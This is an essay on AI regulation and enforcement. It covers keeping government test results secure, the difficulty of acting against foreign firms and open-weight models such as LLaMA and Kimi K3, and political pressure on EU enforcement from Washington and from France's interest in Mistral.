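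Leaked test results can be as dangerous as leaked model weights. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had obtained from the NSA. Within weeks, criminals used one of them to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and disrupted hospitals in England. Criminals could similarly use a government tester's list of questions that defeat a model's safeguards, and an agency that tests several companies' models would hold several such lists.

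To limit the risk of theft, the usual approach is for officials to test the model on the laboratory's own systems, through a controlled connection that doesn't let them download the weights. Only the company then has to protect the weights, which it already does.

When officials test a model on the company's servers, they depend on the company's equipment. They need a way to confirm that they are testing the right model, such as a digital fingerprint of the weights, and that nobody is recording their questions. For a classified test, the laboratory may instead have to install the model at a site the government has approved for secret work.

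The government would still have the results, but it could limit the damage from a leak. It could keep a short conclusion in its general files and use a computer without an internet connection to store the questions that got past the company's safeguards. It would also have to tell the company about those questions so that the company could repair the safeguards.

### Companies abroad and weights that anyone can copy

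The AI Act covers foreign companies, but officials can't always make them obey. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek how it used Italians' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. The app's removal kept many new users away but did not give officials the answers they wanted.

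A fine is also hard to collect from a company with nothing in Europe to seize. Between 2022 and 2024, authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands together fined the American facial-recognition company Clearview AI more than €90 million. The company has no office in the EU and has reportedly not paid. Fines would be much easier to collect from OpenAI and Anthropic because both have offices and many paying customers in Europe.

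A company may be unable to withdraw an open-weight model even if it wants to cooperate with the government. In early 2023 Meta gave researchers the weights of its LLaMA model under a restrictive licence. Within about a week somebody had posted them online. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but people had already downloaded and shared them. A government order to recall the model would have been no more likely to succeed.

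Moonshot's Kimi K3 presents the same problem with a far more capable model. The Next Web gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. If each takes half a byte in a compressed version, the file is 1.4 terabytes:

2,800,000,000,000 × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need at least 18 of them just to hold the model. Few people own that much equipment, which gives governments some leverage over the cloud companies that rent it out. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, but that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points.

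However, renting chips is easy to disguise as ordinary business, and smaller models need far less equipment. The best time to act against a dangerous open-weight model is before its release, but a demand from American or European officials to see an unreleased model in Beijing would probably fail.

### Washington's threats and Europe's own champion

European officials also have to consider how the American government will react. In September 2025 the Commission postponed a fine against Google for abusing its position in online advertising after the EU's trade commissioner reportedly raised concerns about relations with Washington. Four days later it fined the company €2.95 billion, and President Trump threatened a trade investigation that could lead to tariffs. In December, after the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the US State Department barred Thierry Breton,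 a former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the country.

The threats have not stopped enforcement. McNeil reports that the EU imposed billions of euros in fines on large technology companies in the last week of July 2026, just as the AI Office was about to receive its powers. But nobody outside the Commission can count the cases it delayed or never opened. The EU may find this pressure harder to resist over AI, because Europe depends on American models and cloud services and has no leading laboratory to replace them.

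Fear of falling behind also holds governments back. A *New York Times* investigation, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), found that worries about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, partly because doing so might hurt Europe if other countries did not follow. Voss, from von der Leyen's own party, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

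An international agreement would reduce that cost by holding companies elsewhere to similar rules. Uuk reports that the EU renewed its push for one in November, hoping that the Democrats' midterm victory had weakened Trump's opposition. Von der Leyen expected an agreement to take time.

European governments also have a domestic AI company to protect. In late 2023, as lawmakers were finishing the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace its binding duties on general-purpose models with self-regulation. France argued that strict rules would hurt Mistral, the young French laboratory it was counting on to help build an independent AI industry. The duties stayed in the Act, and a few months later Mistral signed a development deal with Microsoft. An insider told Brussels Signal (2024) that members of the European Parliament were "furious". France now has a seat on the board that the AI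 Office must consult before it evaluates a model. The board can't veto an evaluation, but an official who wanted to restrict a Mistral model could expect the French government to object.

American officials have similar reasons to spare OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which they see as essential to staying ahead of China. But this did not protect Anthropic once it had fallen out with the Pentagon over the use of Claude in war. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreigner to use the company's two newest models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.
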